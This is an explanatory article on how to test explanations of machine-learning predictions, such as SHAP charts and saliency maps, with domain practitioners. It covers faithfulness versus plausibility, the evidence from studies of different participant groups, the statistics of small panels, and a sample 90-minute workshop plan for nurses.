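# Evaluating AI explanations with domain practitioners: workshop methods, pitfalls and evidence of usefulness

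## Background: attribution scores and the ways to test an explanation

Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence try to show people why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. Many of these people are domain practitioners, such as radiologists, fraud analysts, lawyers and plant operators, who do the work that the model supports. Developers who want to know whether an explanation helps these practitioners often hold a workshop, a moderated session in which several practitioners examine explanations individually, together or both. The value of the practitioners' answers depends on what the explanation contains and what the session tests.

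A predictive model is a function, fitted to past data, that takes a set of inputs, called features, and returns an output, called a prediction. In a hospital, the features might be a patient's age, blood pressure and laboratory values, and the prediction might be the probability of a complication. People can read a short decision tree directly, but a deep neural network is too complex for that, so developers run a second procedure on the finished model to account for its output. The result is called a post hoc explanation. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that most of the popular methods are local, meaning that they explain one prediction at a time rather than the model's general behaviour.

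Not every model needs an explanation. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) use postal code sorting as an example of a system people accept without one, either because errors have minor consequences or because long experience has shown that the system works. They trace the demand for explanations to "incompleteness", meaning that the designers could not specify everything they wanted from the system, so accuracy alone cannot show whether it is fit for use. For instance, a clinical model may optimise cholesterol control without accounting for whether patients will keep to the treatment. An explanation is supposed to reveal such gaps. The classic example, which Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022) repeat in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, is an image classifier that identified huskies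 by the snow behind them.

US law requires a lender that refuses a loan to send the applicant the principal reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that both the regulation and its purpose require those reasons to reflect the actual basis of the model's decision.

### Feature attribution and a Shapley example

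A feature attribution gives each input a score for its contribution to one prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, count it among the main ways users encounter complex models. The best-known family of attribution methods is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP is based on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players according to what each adds.

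For example, a risk model with two features, A and B, might output 0.10 when neither is known, 0.30 when only A is known, 0.20 when only B is known, and 0.60 when both are known. A's contribution depends on which feature becomes known first. If A is first, it raises the output from 0.10 to 0.30, a contribution of 0.20. If B is first, A raises the output from 0.20 to 0.60, a contribution of 0.40. A's Shapley value is the average of the two contributions, 0.30. B's contributions are 0.10 and 0.30, so its Shapley value is 0.20. The two values add up to 0.50, the total rise from 0.10 to 0.60.

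For any number of features the rule is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $F$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known. With two features both weights equal one half, which gives the simple averages above. With twenty, the sum runs over more than half a million subsets for each feature, so in practice software estimates the values. Lundberg and Lee showed that no other additive attribution has three properties at once. The scores and the starting value add up to the prediction, an absent feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination.

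These properties are attractive, but they do not make the scores easy to interpret. In the example, A and B reinforce each other. Separately they raise the risk by 0.20 and 0.10, but together they raise it by 0.50. The Shapley rule splits the extra 0.20 equally between them, which gives A a score of 0.30 and B a score of 0.20. A bar chart of these scores would look the same for a model in which A and B did not interact and raised the risk by 0.30 and 0.20 separately.

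Most models cannot run with an input missing, so software that treats a feature as "not known" has to fill in a value. It can draw replacement values from the whole reference population, or only from cases that resemble this one in the features already known. Sarpong and Commey note that the two choices agree only when the features are statistically independent, and patients' age and kidney function, for example, are not. A participant cannot tell from the finished chart which choice the developer made. Different attribution methods disagree even more. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such tools in their daily work, and 21 had encountered methods that disagreed about the same prediction, most often about which features ranked highest.

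Even a perfectly computed score describes the model, not cause and effect in the world. *cc-Shapley* (2026) illustrates this with a model that predicts diabetes from two features, a carbohydrate-rich breakfast and a measurement affected by both the disease and the breakfast, such as blood glucose. The breakfast receives a negative score, meaning that it lowers the predicted probability of diabetes. This is because the breakfast can itself raise the reading, so a high reading is weaker evidence of disease in a patient who has just eaten. It would therefore be a mistake to recommend the breakfast on the basis of its score.

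A score also doesn't show what to do next. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives an example with the model $g(x) = x_1 - x_2^2$, two independent features, and a person with $x_1 = 16$ and $x_2 = 4$. The Shapley value of the second feature is then the population average of $x_2^2$ minus 16. If $x_2$ is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the population, that average is 13 and the score is −3. If it is spread evenly between 2 and 8, the average is 28 and the score is +12. The person and the model are the same in both cases. A small increase in $x_2$ would lower the output either way, so someone who raised $x_2$ because its score was positive would get a worse result.

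For images, the features are pixels, and feature attributions usually appear as a saliency map, a heat map drawn over the picture. An early version appeared in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). Some methods calculate how much a small change in each pixel would change the model's score for a class such as "pneumonia". Others cover one patch of the image at a time and record how the score changes. A warm area over the lung means that the score is sensitive to that part of the image. The map doesn't show whether the score depends on the density of the tissue there, the edge of a rib, or a label that a technician stuck on the film.

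### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did. Plausibility, which some papers call alignment, is how well the explanation agrees with what the person judging it already believes. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized researchers for often conflating the two. They gave the example of a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending with an explanation and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. They wrote that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in this case.

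An attribution map can look convincing without reflecting what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) took trained image classifiers and replaced the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until nothing of the training remained. A faithful map ought to change a great deal under this treatment, but maps from Guided Backpropagation did not change at all. They still traced the object in the photograph, much as an edge detector does without using a model, so anyone judging by eye would have approved of them. Maps from two other methods, plain gradients and Grad-CAM, did change, and those methods passed the test.

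The husky classifier is the opposite case. A faithful map for it would highlight the snow. A dog breeder would find that absurd, although the model's reliance on snow is the most important thing to know about it.

The problem persists in newer systems. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) ran three checks on heat maps from medical vision-language models, which process images together with text. The first compared the maps with boxes marking the abnormality, using shifted or random boxes as controls. The second compared them with outlines drawn by radiologists. The third covered small patches of each image in turn to see whether the highlighted patches affected the output. Every vision-language model failed at least one check, while the classifiers trained on chest X-rays that served as controls passed all three. So saliency maps can pass these checks, but a good result for one model may not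 carry over to another. Only the third check tests what the model used, so the first two are weaker evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that comparison with human annotations shifts an evaluation towards plausibility, because annotations record what the model should have used.

The same argument applies to expert opinion. Jacovi and Goldberg reasoned that practitioners cannot tell from an explanation whether it is faithful, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Approval in a workshop is therefore mainly evidence of plausibility, and experts may well favour explanations that match their beliefs.

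### Three kinds of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted tests of explanations by how much of the real situation they keep.

Functionally grounded evaluation scores explanations by a formal criterion, without human participants. One common measure, comprehensiveness, is how far the model's output falls after deleting the features that an explanation ranks highest. In the risk example, deleting A lowers the output from 0.60 to 0.20 and deleting B lowers it only to 0.30, so the test supports ranking A above B. Another measure, sufficiency, is how much of the output is lost after keeping only the top-ranked features. The two measures can conflict. If either of two shadows on an X-ray is enough to produce the prediction, an explanation that names one of them scores perfectly on sufficiency but zero on comprehensiveness, because the other shadow still produces the prediction. Shanklin and colleagues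 prove that these two measures and a third, infidelity, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, and they conclude that whoever picks a measure has to justify the choice by the use at hand.

Deletion also has a practical weakness, which *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) discusses in a case study on breast MRI. If the researcher replaces the deleted pixels with a fixed value, the output may fall because the image is now unlike any in the training data, which confounds the test. For vision transformers, a newer type of image model, researchers can avoid this by masking the region inside the network's attention mechanism, but few in medical imaging do so yet.

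Human-grounded evaluation gives people a simplified task in place of the real one, such as choosing the better of two explanations or predicting the model's output from the input and the explanation. Crowd workers often do these proxy tasks. Lundberg and Lee ran an early example on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They described a sickness score that was 5 when a patient had only one of the two symptoms, fever or cough, 2 when the patient had both and 0 when the patient had neither. They then asked 30 people to divide the credit for a score of 2 between the symptoms. The answers agreed better with SHAP than with a rival method. Intuition was a reasonable standard here because the participants knew the whole rule. Nobody knows a hospital's neural network that well, so the same test on such a model would measure little except how plausible the explanation seems.

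Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing their real task on realistic cases. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) describes one such study, on fraud. Professional analysts reviewed past transactions from an online merchant and approved, declined or escalated each one, with explanations in some conditions but not others. The researchers measured how much wrong decisions would have cost the merchant. They say such a study should have real data, real users, the real task with measures that reflect the organisation's goals, and a design that isolates what the explanation adds to the prediction alone.

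A good result in this kind of test does not establish that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, but the highlighting would show nothing about how the model reached its output.

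The practitioner workshop does not fit neatly into this scheme. It has real users, which is an advantage over most studies with crowd workers, but it often lacks the real task. A fraud analyst in a meeting room discusses a handful of cases that the developer selected, with no queue waiting and no money at stake. Doshi-Velez and Kim counted an experiment with domain experts as application-grounded even when the task was simpler than the real one or only part of it, so a workshop in which participants make decisions that somebody scores could qualify. Amarasinghe and colleagues are stricter, and observe that much of the research with practitioners explores what users need without measuring whether existing methods meet the need. By their criteria, a workshop that only collects opinions falls short on both the task and the design. It yields perceived usefulness, which is how much participants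 say an explanation helps. Decision utility, the measured change in the quality, speed or cost of their decisions, requires comparing decisions made with and without the explanation.

Few papers on explainable AI report testing with people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) identified 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large publication database and confirmed human testing in 128, or 0.7 percent. The true share is probably higher, because they read only the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts contained terms such as "user evaluation" or "interview". They note that even a tenfold undercount would put the share at 7 percent. Several of the 128 papers relied on two or three domain experts, and many asked participants little more than whether they found the output explainable.

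## What changes when participants are professionals rather than crowd workers

Few papers test explanations with people, and most participants in those tests do not do the work that the model should support. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) concludes that the vast majority of user studies recruit non-experts. Many of these are crowd workers, who do short paid tasks on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. Suh and colleagues also found many college students, and doubted that they can stand in for the doctors, pilots and cybersecurity experts meant to use the tools. Other studies recruit data scientists, who understand models but often know little about medicine, banking or other fields that use them.

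Each group can answer some questions and not others.

| Participants | Domain knowledge | Motivation and accountability | Availability and cost | Reasonable evidence for | Weak evidence for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | Everyday knowledge | Pay; a mistake costs a bonus at most | Hundreds, at a dollar or two each for a short task | Whether people can read a display; effects on tasks that anyone can do | Whether specialists would catch the model's errors |
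| Students | Their own subject | Pay, credit or interest; no responsibility for real cases | Easy for university researchers to reach | Confusing wording and layout; how novices learn | The judgement of experienced staff |
| Data scientists | The model and its data, less often the field | They answer for the model, seldom for decisions made with it | Often colleagues of the developer; expensive time | Whether an explanation helps to find faults in a model | Whether it helps a clinician or an analyst to decide |
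| Domain practitioners | The field and its routines, seldom machine learning | They answer for real decisions, but not for practice cases | Few, busy and expensive | What the work requires; effects on professional decisions, if the study measures them | Faithfulness; averages, if the panel is small |

Crowd workers cost much less than professionals. For the experiments in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), the researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers $1.40 for five to eight minutes. They analysed answers from 250 participants across three image tasks, for a total of $350, not counting platform fees or the people they screened out. They accepted only workers with a long record of approved tasks, and they added a question that anyone paying attention should get right. Such checks are sensible, because crowd workers often want to finish quickly and, according to the *Survey for Categorising*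 paper, may interact with a system less than other users do. But the checks only establish that a worker is attentive, and can't make up for a lack of specialist knowledge, such as radiology.

Researchers therefore tend to choose tasks that crowd workers can do. *Conversational Explanations* (2025), a study of people discussing explanations with a chatbot, used image classification because it needs little domain expertise. Such tasks are a fair way to study how the general public understands a heat map, but they leave most of a professional's expertise unused.

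Students have the same difficulty with medical tasks. In *Transferable XAI* (2026), 16 university students judged predictions in more than one domain. One said it would be useful to know the factors behind heart disease. Another multiplied the new case's attributes by factors from the explanation of a different prediction task, although the two tasks had different factors. Such errors can show how novices generalise, but a cardiologist would have less reason to make them.

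Data scientists have the opposite knowledge gap to domain practitioners, and they look for different things in an explanation. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that machine-learning experts focused on the processing steps and their intermediate outputs, while domain users prioritized global surrogates, which are simple models that imitate the whole complex model. *Explanation User Interfaces* (2025), a review of interfaces, found that studies measuring the task performance of AI experts typically concern computer-science work such as networking or machine learning itself, so a good result in these studies is evidence that explanations help data scientists with their own work.

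Accountability is harder to bring into a study than knowledge, and recruiting professionals does not by itself reproduce the caution they show at work.

### Familiar and unfamiliar digits

Comparing doctors with crowd workers makes the effect of domain knowledge hard to isolate, because the two groups also differ in age, education, pay and patience. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, avoided this problem by testing the same people on different material. They showed 96 native English speakers on Prolific a neural network's classifications of handwritten digits. Half the digits were ordinary Arabic numerals, and half were in Kannada, an Indian script that the researchers expected participants not to know.

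Before each half, participants saw a standard image of every digit with its label. For each classification, they then saw the three most similar training images as an explanation, and rated how correct the classification was and how much the explanation helped. The network was about 96 percent accurate, but Ford and Keane deliberately chose misclassifications for 9 of the 21 items in each script.

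Participants recognised nearly all of the correct classifications for the familiar digits and 90 percent for the Kannada digits. They identified 77 percent of the errors on familiar digits but only 43 percent on Kannada digits. These percentages appear to leave out undecided answers, since 96 people judging 12 correct items would give 1,152 ratings, and the paper counts 1,144 for the familiar digits and 1,097 for Kannada. Participants spent about 15 seconds per error on both kinds of digits, so they did not make up for their lack of knowledge by looking longer.

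A researcher who had collected only ratings would have had little reason to suspect that participants were missing more than half of the errors with Kannada digits. On a five-point scale, they rated the helpfulness of explanations of errors at 3.71 on average with Kannada digits and 3.49 with familiar digits. Their trust in the system did not differ significantly between the scripts.

This experiment supports a warning about proxy users. If people cannot tell when the model is wrong, their reactions are poor evidence of how a specialist would handle its errors, which is where an explanation matters most. The experiment does not establish whether the examples helped or misled participants, because everyone saw explanations. None of the participants were professionals either, and reading numerals since childhood is a rough substitute for training in radiology.

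*The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2024) compared experts with non-experts on the same task. The 136 participants identified birds in 12 photographs, first alone and then with advice and an explanation from an AI that was wrong on half of the photographs. An initial test divided the participants into 83 experts, who averaged 84 percent, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39 percent. When the AI's advice was wrong, experts who had first answered correctly were more likely than non-experts to keep their answer. Non-experts depended more on the explanation. When the AI's advice was right, a correct explanation did more to persuade non-experts to change a wrong answer than it did to persuade experts.

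With the AI's help, non-experts reached 46 percent accuracy with explanations in words and 43 percent with example images, compared with 50 percent for the AI alone. Experts did better than the AI alone. Testing only novices would have led researchers to conclude that people cannot improve on this model's accuracy, and to overestimate how strongly a correct explanation affects experts. Participants received the advice and explanation together, so the results do not show how much of the gain in accuracy came from the explanation.

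In the study by Morrison and colleagues, the experts were people who knew birds, whatever their job. Only 45 of the 136 participants worked mainly in biology, conservation or the environment. The researchers chose birds partly because it is easier to find birders with time to spare than radiologists with time to spare. Skilled amateurs are a good compromise, but some fields, such as mammography, have none.

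### The peer-review matching study

Scientific conferences use software to match submitted papers with reviewers. The software gives each candidate reviewer an affinity score, which measures how similar the reviewer's past papers are to the submission. A senior academic called a meta-reviewer then makes the final choice. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching*, wanted to know whether highlighted text would help with that choice. Meta-reviewers were hard to recruit, conference systems were complicated to build on, and feedback on each assignment would have been slow. So they designed a proxy task in which crowd workers read a short news summary and picked the article it came from out of three candidates, each with an affinity score.

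The 271 participants included in the analysis answered 16 questions, with three minutes for each and bonuses for speed and accuracy. In the 12 hard questions, the three articles covered the same topic and differed only in small details. The control group saw only the scores. Other participants also saw highlights from SHAP, an automatic summariser, or one of two methods the researchers had built for the task. Those two methods marked sentences in the article that resembled sentences in the summary.

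On the hard questions, the control group chose correctly 46.6 percent of the time. Accuracy fell to 35.2 percent with SHAP, barely above the 33.3 percent expected from guessing, and to 36.7 percent with the summariser's highlights. The better of the two task-specific methods raised accuracy to 58.6 percent and cut the average time from 41.7 to 32.9 seconds.

One example, about a volcano in Chile, shows why SHAP did poorly. Only one article mentioned rising river levels, and the SHAP highlights did not visibly include that phrase. SHAP marks the words that affected the affinity score, but on the hard questions the highest-scoring article was the right one only a third of the time. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of that score would therefore have drawn readers to the wrong details.

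Most participants in every group with highlights nevertheless said the highlights were helpful. In a later article, *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023), Chen and Talwalkar described this as explanations making users "more confident". The evidence they cite is the answer to the helpfulness question, so the study shows that most participants found the highlights helpful even though decisions were worse. It is weaker evidence that confidence rose, since a control group without highlights could not answer the same question.

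The mechanism would probably hold for real meta-reviewers, because it depends on what SHAP describes and not on who is reading. The size of the effect might differ, because a meta-reviewer often knows the candidates' work already and could ignore a bad highlight, whereas the crowd workers had only the text in front of them. In April 2023 Chen and Talwalkar said they planned to move the task-specific method to more realistic peer-review settings. They had also worked with professional fraud analysts, whose decisions did not improve with popular explanations either, but that task was too different for the two studies to provide a direct comparison of proxy and real users.

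In an earlier survey that Kim and colleagues cite, 20 percent of meta-reviewers from language-technology conferences found affinity scores "not very useful or not useful at all". They preferred to know whether a candidate had worked on similar tasks, datasets or methods. A developer who asked only crowd workers would have learned which highlights worked on news articles, but would not have learned about this preference.

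### Why experts are hard to reach, and who can help

Fraud analysts had to take time from their daily work to join the study that Chen and Talwalkar describe. The two researchers therefore recommend starting with tests that need fewer resources and trying only the explanations that pass with real users. In one such test, which involves no people, the researcher trains a second model on exactly what a participant would see, including the explanation, and checks whether it can learn the right answer. If the model cannot, the display may lack the necessary information. If it can, a person may still fail to use that information, so the test can only reduce the number of explanations to try with users.

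*Lessons from Usable ML Deployments and Application to Wind Turbine Monitoring* (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes three difficulties from the team's earlier work with call screeners in child welfare. The screeners often had to give up time outside working hours for formal studies. Users without machine-learning experience found it hard to say which explanations would help them, and the developers did not know the field well enough to work with the users directly.

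Zytek and colleagues proposed working through "bridges", employees who already deal with both developers and domain experts. In child welfare, these were social scientists, who organised the contact with the screeners. At the wind-turbine company, the bridge was the monitoring and analysis team, which monitors a model that uses about 1,400 features, such as component temperatures and vibration, to predict when a turbine's brake pad will fail. When the model raises an alert, the team summarises the evidence for the operations and maintenance team, for instance that the brake caliper has been getting hotter. The operations team then decides how to respond. It may send technicians up the turbine, which is expensive and potentially dangerous.

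Bridges can test an early version, describe features in words that engineers use, and remove obviously useless displays before the engineers spend time on them. They are a poor substitute for the engineers at the final stage, because someone who works with models every day may read a SHAP chart easily and never notice where a maintenance engineer would go wrong.

The plan for the turbines allowed for this by measuring results in live use, after the monitoring team had approved the interface. Zytek and colleagues intended to compare one to three months of data with similar past periods. Brake-pad failures were too rare to be a good measure, at about one a month across all turbines. They thought the share of alerts that the operations team investigates further was more promising. However, that share could also rise if a persuasive display sent technicians after false alarms, and a comparison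 with the past would not separate the effect of the explanations from that of the model. They had not yet carried out this evaluation when they published the paper.

### What a panel of five can show

Many evaluations rely on a handful of experts because experts are scarce. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, Algeffari, Alhasson and Alharbi (2026) asked five clinicians at one institution to rate SHAP explanations on a five-point scale. The highest score, 4.60 with a standard deviation of 0.55, was for whether the features agreed with established clinical knowledge. If the ratings were whole numbers, three clinicians must have answered 5 and two must have answered 4. If one of the 5s had been a 3, the average would have been 4.20.

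The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95 percent confidence interval, calculated so that, over many repeated samples, 95 percent of such intervals would contain the true average. For five people, the multiplier from the t-distribution is 2.776, which gives

$$4.60 \pm 2.776 \times \frac{0.55}{\sqrt{5}} = 4.60 \pm 0.68$$

or about 3.9 to 5.3. The top of the interval is impossible on a five-point scale, a sign that the formula's assumption of a roughly normal distribution fits badly here. Another item asked whether the SHAP summary plot was easy to understand without technical training. It scored 3.60 with a standard deviation of 0.89, and the same calculation gives an interval from 2.5 to 4.7, which runs from mild disagreement to near-complete agreement. To narrow the interval for the 4.60 item to a quarter of a point on either side, the researchers would have needed about 22 clinicians,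 assuming the same spread. Even then the result would apply to clinicians like these, and five colleagues at one institution are not a random sample of the profession.

The arithmetic is much kinder to a panel that looks for problems. Suppose 40 percent of users would misread a chart in a particular way. The chance that one participant does not is 0.6, so the chance that at least one of five does is

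$$1 - 0.6^5 \approx 0.92$$

A misreading that affects 40 percent of users has a 78 percent chance of being seen with three participants, assuming that participants work independently and the moderator notices every misreading. If the moderator notices only half, the chance with five participants falls to 67 percent. A misreading that affects one user in ten has only a 41 percent chance of appearing among five participants, and a developer would need 29 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it.

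Developers don't need a precise estimate of how common a problem is before they fix it. In the diabetes study, two of the five clinicians said that the summary plot needed more explanation. An endocrinologist warned that colleagues without data-science training might mistake the size of a SHAP value for the size of a clinical effect. The warning doesn't establish how many clinicians would do so, but it gives the developers a specific misreading to test for and correct, which an average of 4.60 does not.

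Percentages from small panels need the same caution as averages. Al-bakri, Bejuri and colleagues (2025), in *A Feature-Augmented Explainable Artificial Intelligence Model for Diagnosing Alzheimer's Disease*, reported a "100% trust score" from five doctors. The score counted one doctor who trusted the system fully and four who trusted it conditionally and wanted further clarification. Even if all five had trusted it fully, the exact 95 percent interval would run from 48 to 100 percent. Counting only the doctor with full trust gives 20 percent, with an interval from below 1 percent to 72 percent. Al-bakri and colleagues call the study a pilot and attribute its size to physicians' limited time. They also give three different accounts of the doctors' experience, which makes it harder to know whom the five could represent. *Survey for Categorising* recommends that studies report participants'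 education, years of experience, role and certifications, which would take only one sentence for a panel this small.

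## How to plan and run a workshop on explanations

Five practitioners will probably expose a common misreading of a chart, but only if each of them can show how they read it. A moderator who puts a SHAP chart on a screen and asks for opinions will mostly learn what the first speaker thinks. Changing the format or the order of steps can produce much better evidence from the same five people.

### Matching the format to the question

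In an individual think-aloud session, one participant works through a task while saying what they are looking at and thinking. This is the best format for finding out how people interpret a display, because the moderator can see where someone goes wrong. It is a bad way to measure speed, since talking slows people down.

A focus group is a moderated discussion among several people. It can show whether two nurses would act differently on the same prediction, and how each responds when the other objects. It is unreliable for counting opinions, because participants hear one another's answers before giving their own. In a co-design workshop, practitioners and developers sketch or rearrange displays together, which helps show what practitioners would want to see and when. The workshop doesn't test whether the resulting display improves their work. A questionnaire is the obvious choice for finding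 out how common a view is across a large staff, and follow-up interviews can then establish why people hold it.

*Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from the European research project EXPLAIN, which ended in April 2025, advises developers to decide on the purpose of an evaluation before choosing a method. It also recommends matching the method to the prototype. A rough sketch is enough for questions about basic usability, but an experiment on how people perform a complex task needs something close to the finished product.

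The evidence that interviews are the most efficient way to learn what users need explained is narrower than their reputation suggests. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) cites this finding in a case study of a Norwegian team that built a model to predict cerebral palsy from videos of infants. The original source, *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?* (Klünder, 2025; first author Martin Obaidi), studied an ordinary web-based personnel management system at a German IT consulting company, not an AI system. Employees named the things they wanted explained in two focus groups of six, 18 individual interviews and an online survey with 188 usable responses.

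When the researchers asked about needs without offering categories, interviews produced 12.7 distinct needs per person-hour, the survey 9.2 and the focus group 5.9. The paper's text gives the highest rate as 12.42 and attributes it to interviews that began with a list of categories, but its table shows that the highest rate came from the open interviews, which yielded 96 needs in 7 hours and 34 minutes. The text also gives shorter times for interviews and longer times for focus groups than the table does, so using the text's times would widen the gap between interviews and focus groups.

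The ranking still rests on very few groups. Each version of the focus group ran once, and the members knew each other well in one group but not in the other. The researchers ran no significance tests and left analysis time out of the person-hours. Only 24 of the 327 distinct needs came up in both the open interviews and the survey.

Klünder did not compare these methods with observation, which mattered most at the Norwegian hospital. Clinicians there offered little when asked directly what explanations they wanted, and made their useful requests when they tried an early version. The efficiency finding is therefore a good reason to interview people about software they already use, but gives little reason to expect them to specify an explanation for a model they have never seen.

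One result favours having moderators ask practitioners what they want to know before showing them a list of explanation types, though the groups were small. Nine interviewees named 96 distinct needs unprompted, and 133 in total after they saw a list of categories. Another nine, who saw the list at the start, named 105 in total. Interviews that began without the list took about four minutes longer on average.

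### Preparing the decision, the cases and the participants

The first step is to name the decision the explanation should support, such as whether a nurse should call a doctor now or repeat the observations in an hour. An explanation can be useful for one decision and irrelevant to another. If the team skips this step, participants judge the chart as a picture and typically call it "interesting". EXPLAIN Project suggests writing each requirement as a question a user might ask about the model, which makes it easier to see what information the user lacks.

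Next, the team chooses the cases. Some should contain wrong predictions, because if the model is always right, a participant who always agrees with it will look as competent as one who checks. The set should also include explanations with known faults, because otherwise the team can't tell whether participants approve only of good explanations or of any explanation.

Planting faults in a workshop task can reveal problems with participants' understanding that ratings alone would miss. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues built six common problems into a task on census data and asked 11 data scientists to explore a model with SHAP or another explanation tool. For one problem, the researchers set the age of 10 percent of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike in the predictions at that age. Four of the 11 participants noticed something wrong. One participant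 who saw the spike said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any expression of confusion or suspicion as a success. Yet participants rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

A workshop needs both faults that practitioners can detect and faults that they can't. An attentive nurse can catch a heart rate on a chart that differs from the patient's notes. But nobody can tell by looking that the developer has swapped the scores of two familiar vital signs, because either order is medically sensible. The swap works as a control, because if participants like the false chart as much as the true ones, their approval is not evidence of faithfulness.

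Participants should know from the start that some predictions and charts contain errors, but not which ones. This is fairer to them and avoids an unpleasant surprise at the end. However, it will probably make them more vigilant than they are at work, so they are likely to catch a larger share of the errors than they normally would.

Teaching people to read the display takes longer than developers expect. In a follow-up survey by Kaur and colleagues, 197 people with machine-learning experience had access to a tutorial, but only 5.6 percent accurately described the score axis on charts of single predictions, and about half did not understand it at all. Domain practitioners usually start with less knowledge of such charts.

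Facilitators can check understanding better by having participants explain in their own words what a bar means, and then answer a question they would get wrong if they had made a common misreading, than by asking whether everyone has understood. For example, *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) describes a display that combines a heat map of attribution scores with squares whose size represents how many of the model's rules involve a feature. A large square does not imply a large effect on the prediction. In the paper's weather data, the minimum height of a cloud event appears in many rules but has mostly pale colours. Asking participants which feature moves the prediction most would show who was reading the squares instead of the colours.

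Without such a check, the team cannot tell whether a participant has rejected an explanation or misread it. Someone who fails the check should get more teaching and stay in the session. The failure is also a finding, because colleagues who never attend a workshop will have to read the same chart with less help.

### From private judgement to group discussion

Each participant should record their own judgement of a case before seeing the model's prediction. Without this baseline, the organisers can't tell whether a nurse who agrees with the model was persuaded by it or already thought so. For ethical reasons, the team at the Norwegian hospital could show clinicians a prediction only after the clinicians had decided on the infant's further treatment.

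Participants next see the prediction, without the explanation. If both appear together, as they did in the bird experiment by Morrison and colleagues, nobody can separate the effect of the prediction from that of the explanation. Pausing before the explanation also shows what participants want to know. Sporsem and colleagues report that the team deliberately left explanations out of its first version to prompt questions. The clinicians said little about the first prediction, which matched their view, but when they slightly disagreed with the prediction for the second infant, one asked what the model had seen. It therefore helps to include cases on which practitioners and the model are likely to differ.

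Participants then see the explanation, decide again and write down their reactions privately. These notes are the only record of what each person thought before hearing the others. People tend to shift towards the view of a group or a senior colleague, so if the moderator skips the writing, six participants may give similar opinions only because five of them adopted the sixth's.

Discussion should wait until everyone has finished all the cases. If the group discusses the first case immediately and someone points out a fault, everybody will look for the same fault in the second. Waiting also lets the group concentrate on the cases people disagreed about, where their reasons are most informative. In a closing debrief, the moderator reveals the wrong predictions and planted faults, so that nobody goes back to work believing a false chart. The moderator then asks what participants would now answer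 differently. This is also the best time to ask whether the cases resembled their normal work.

### A 90-minute session with six nurses

Suppose a hospital is testing a model that estimates each patient's chance of deteriorating within 12 hours. A bar chart shows the five measurements with the largest SHAP scores. A nurse must decide whether to continue routine observations, observe the patient every hour or call a doctor.

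The developers choose eight past patients. Six have unaltered charts, four with correct predictions and two with wrong ones, a false alarm and a missed deterioration. The other two have correct predictions but faulty charts. One chart shows another patient's heart rate, and in the other the developers have swapped the scores for breathing rate and oxygen level. Before the session, two senior clinicians who will not take part agree on the best action for each patient, using the information available at the time.

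| Minutes | Activity | Main prompt | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–8 | The moderator explains the decision, warns that some predictions and charts contain errors, and asks for consent | "We are testing the display, not you." | Each nurse's role, ward and years of experience |
| 8–20 | The nurses learn the chart on two practice patients and answer four questions on paper | "In your own words, what does the length of this bar mean?" | 24 answers, and a note of who needed more teaching |
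| 20–60 | The nurses work through eight patients in silence, at five minutes each | "What would you do for this patient now?" | 144 decisions with confidence ratings, and 48 written reactions |
| 60–80 | The group discusses the three patients on whom the private answers differed most | "What did you write for this patient, and why?" | A recording of reasons, objections and changes of mind |
| 80–90 | The moderator reveals the errors and hands out a final sheet | "What, if anything, would you answer differently now?" | Second thoughts, and comments on how realistic the cases were |

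For each patient, the nurses have 90 seconds to read a summary of the notes, choose an action and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. They then turn the page, see the prediction and have 45 seconds to choose again. Next, they study the chart on the following page for a minute. In the last 105 seconds, they choose a final action and answer the question "What, if anything, did you take from the chart?" They may not turn back to change an earlier answer.

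Paper booklets let the nurses see the patients in different orders. Three can start with patient one and three with patient five, so tiredness does not always affect the same cases. Five minutes per patient is tight, and a moderator who falls behind should drop a patient instead of cutting the private writing.

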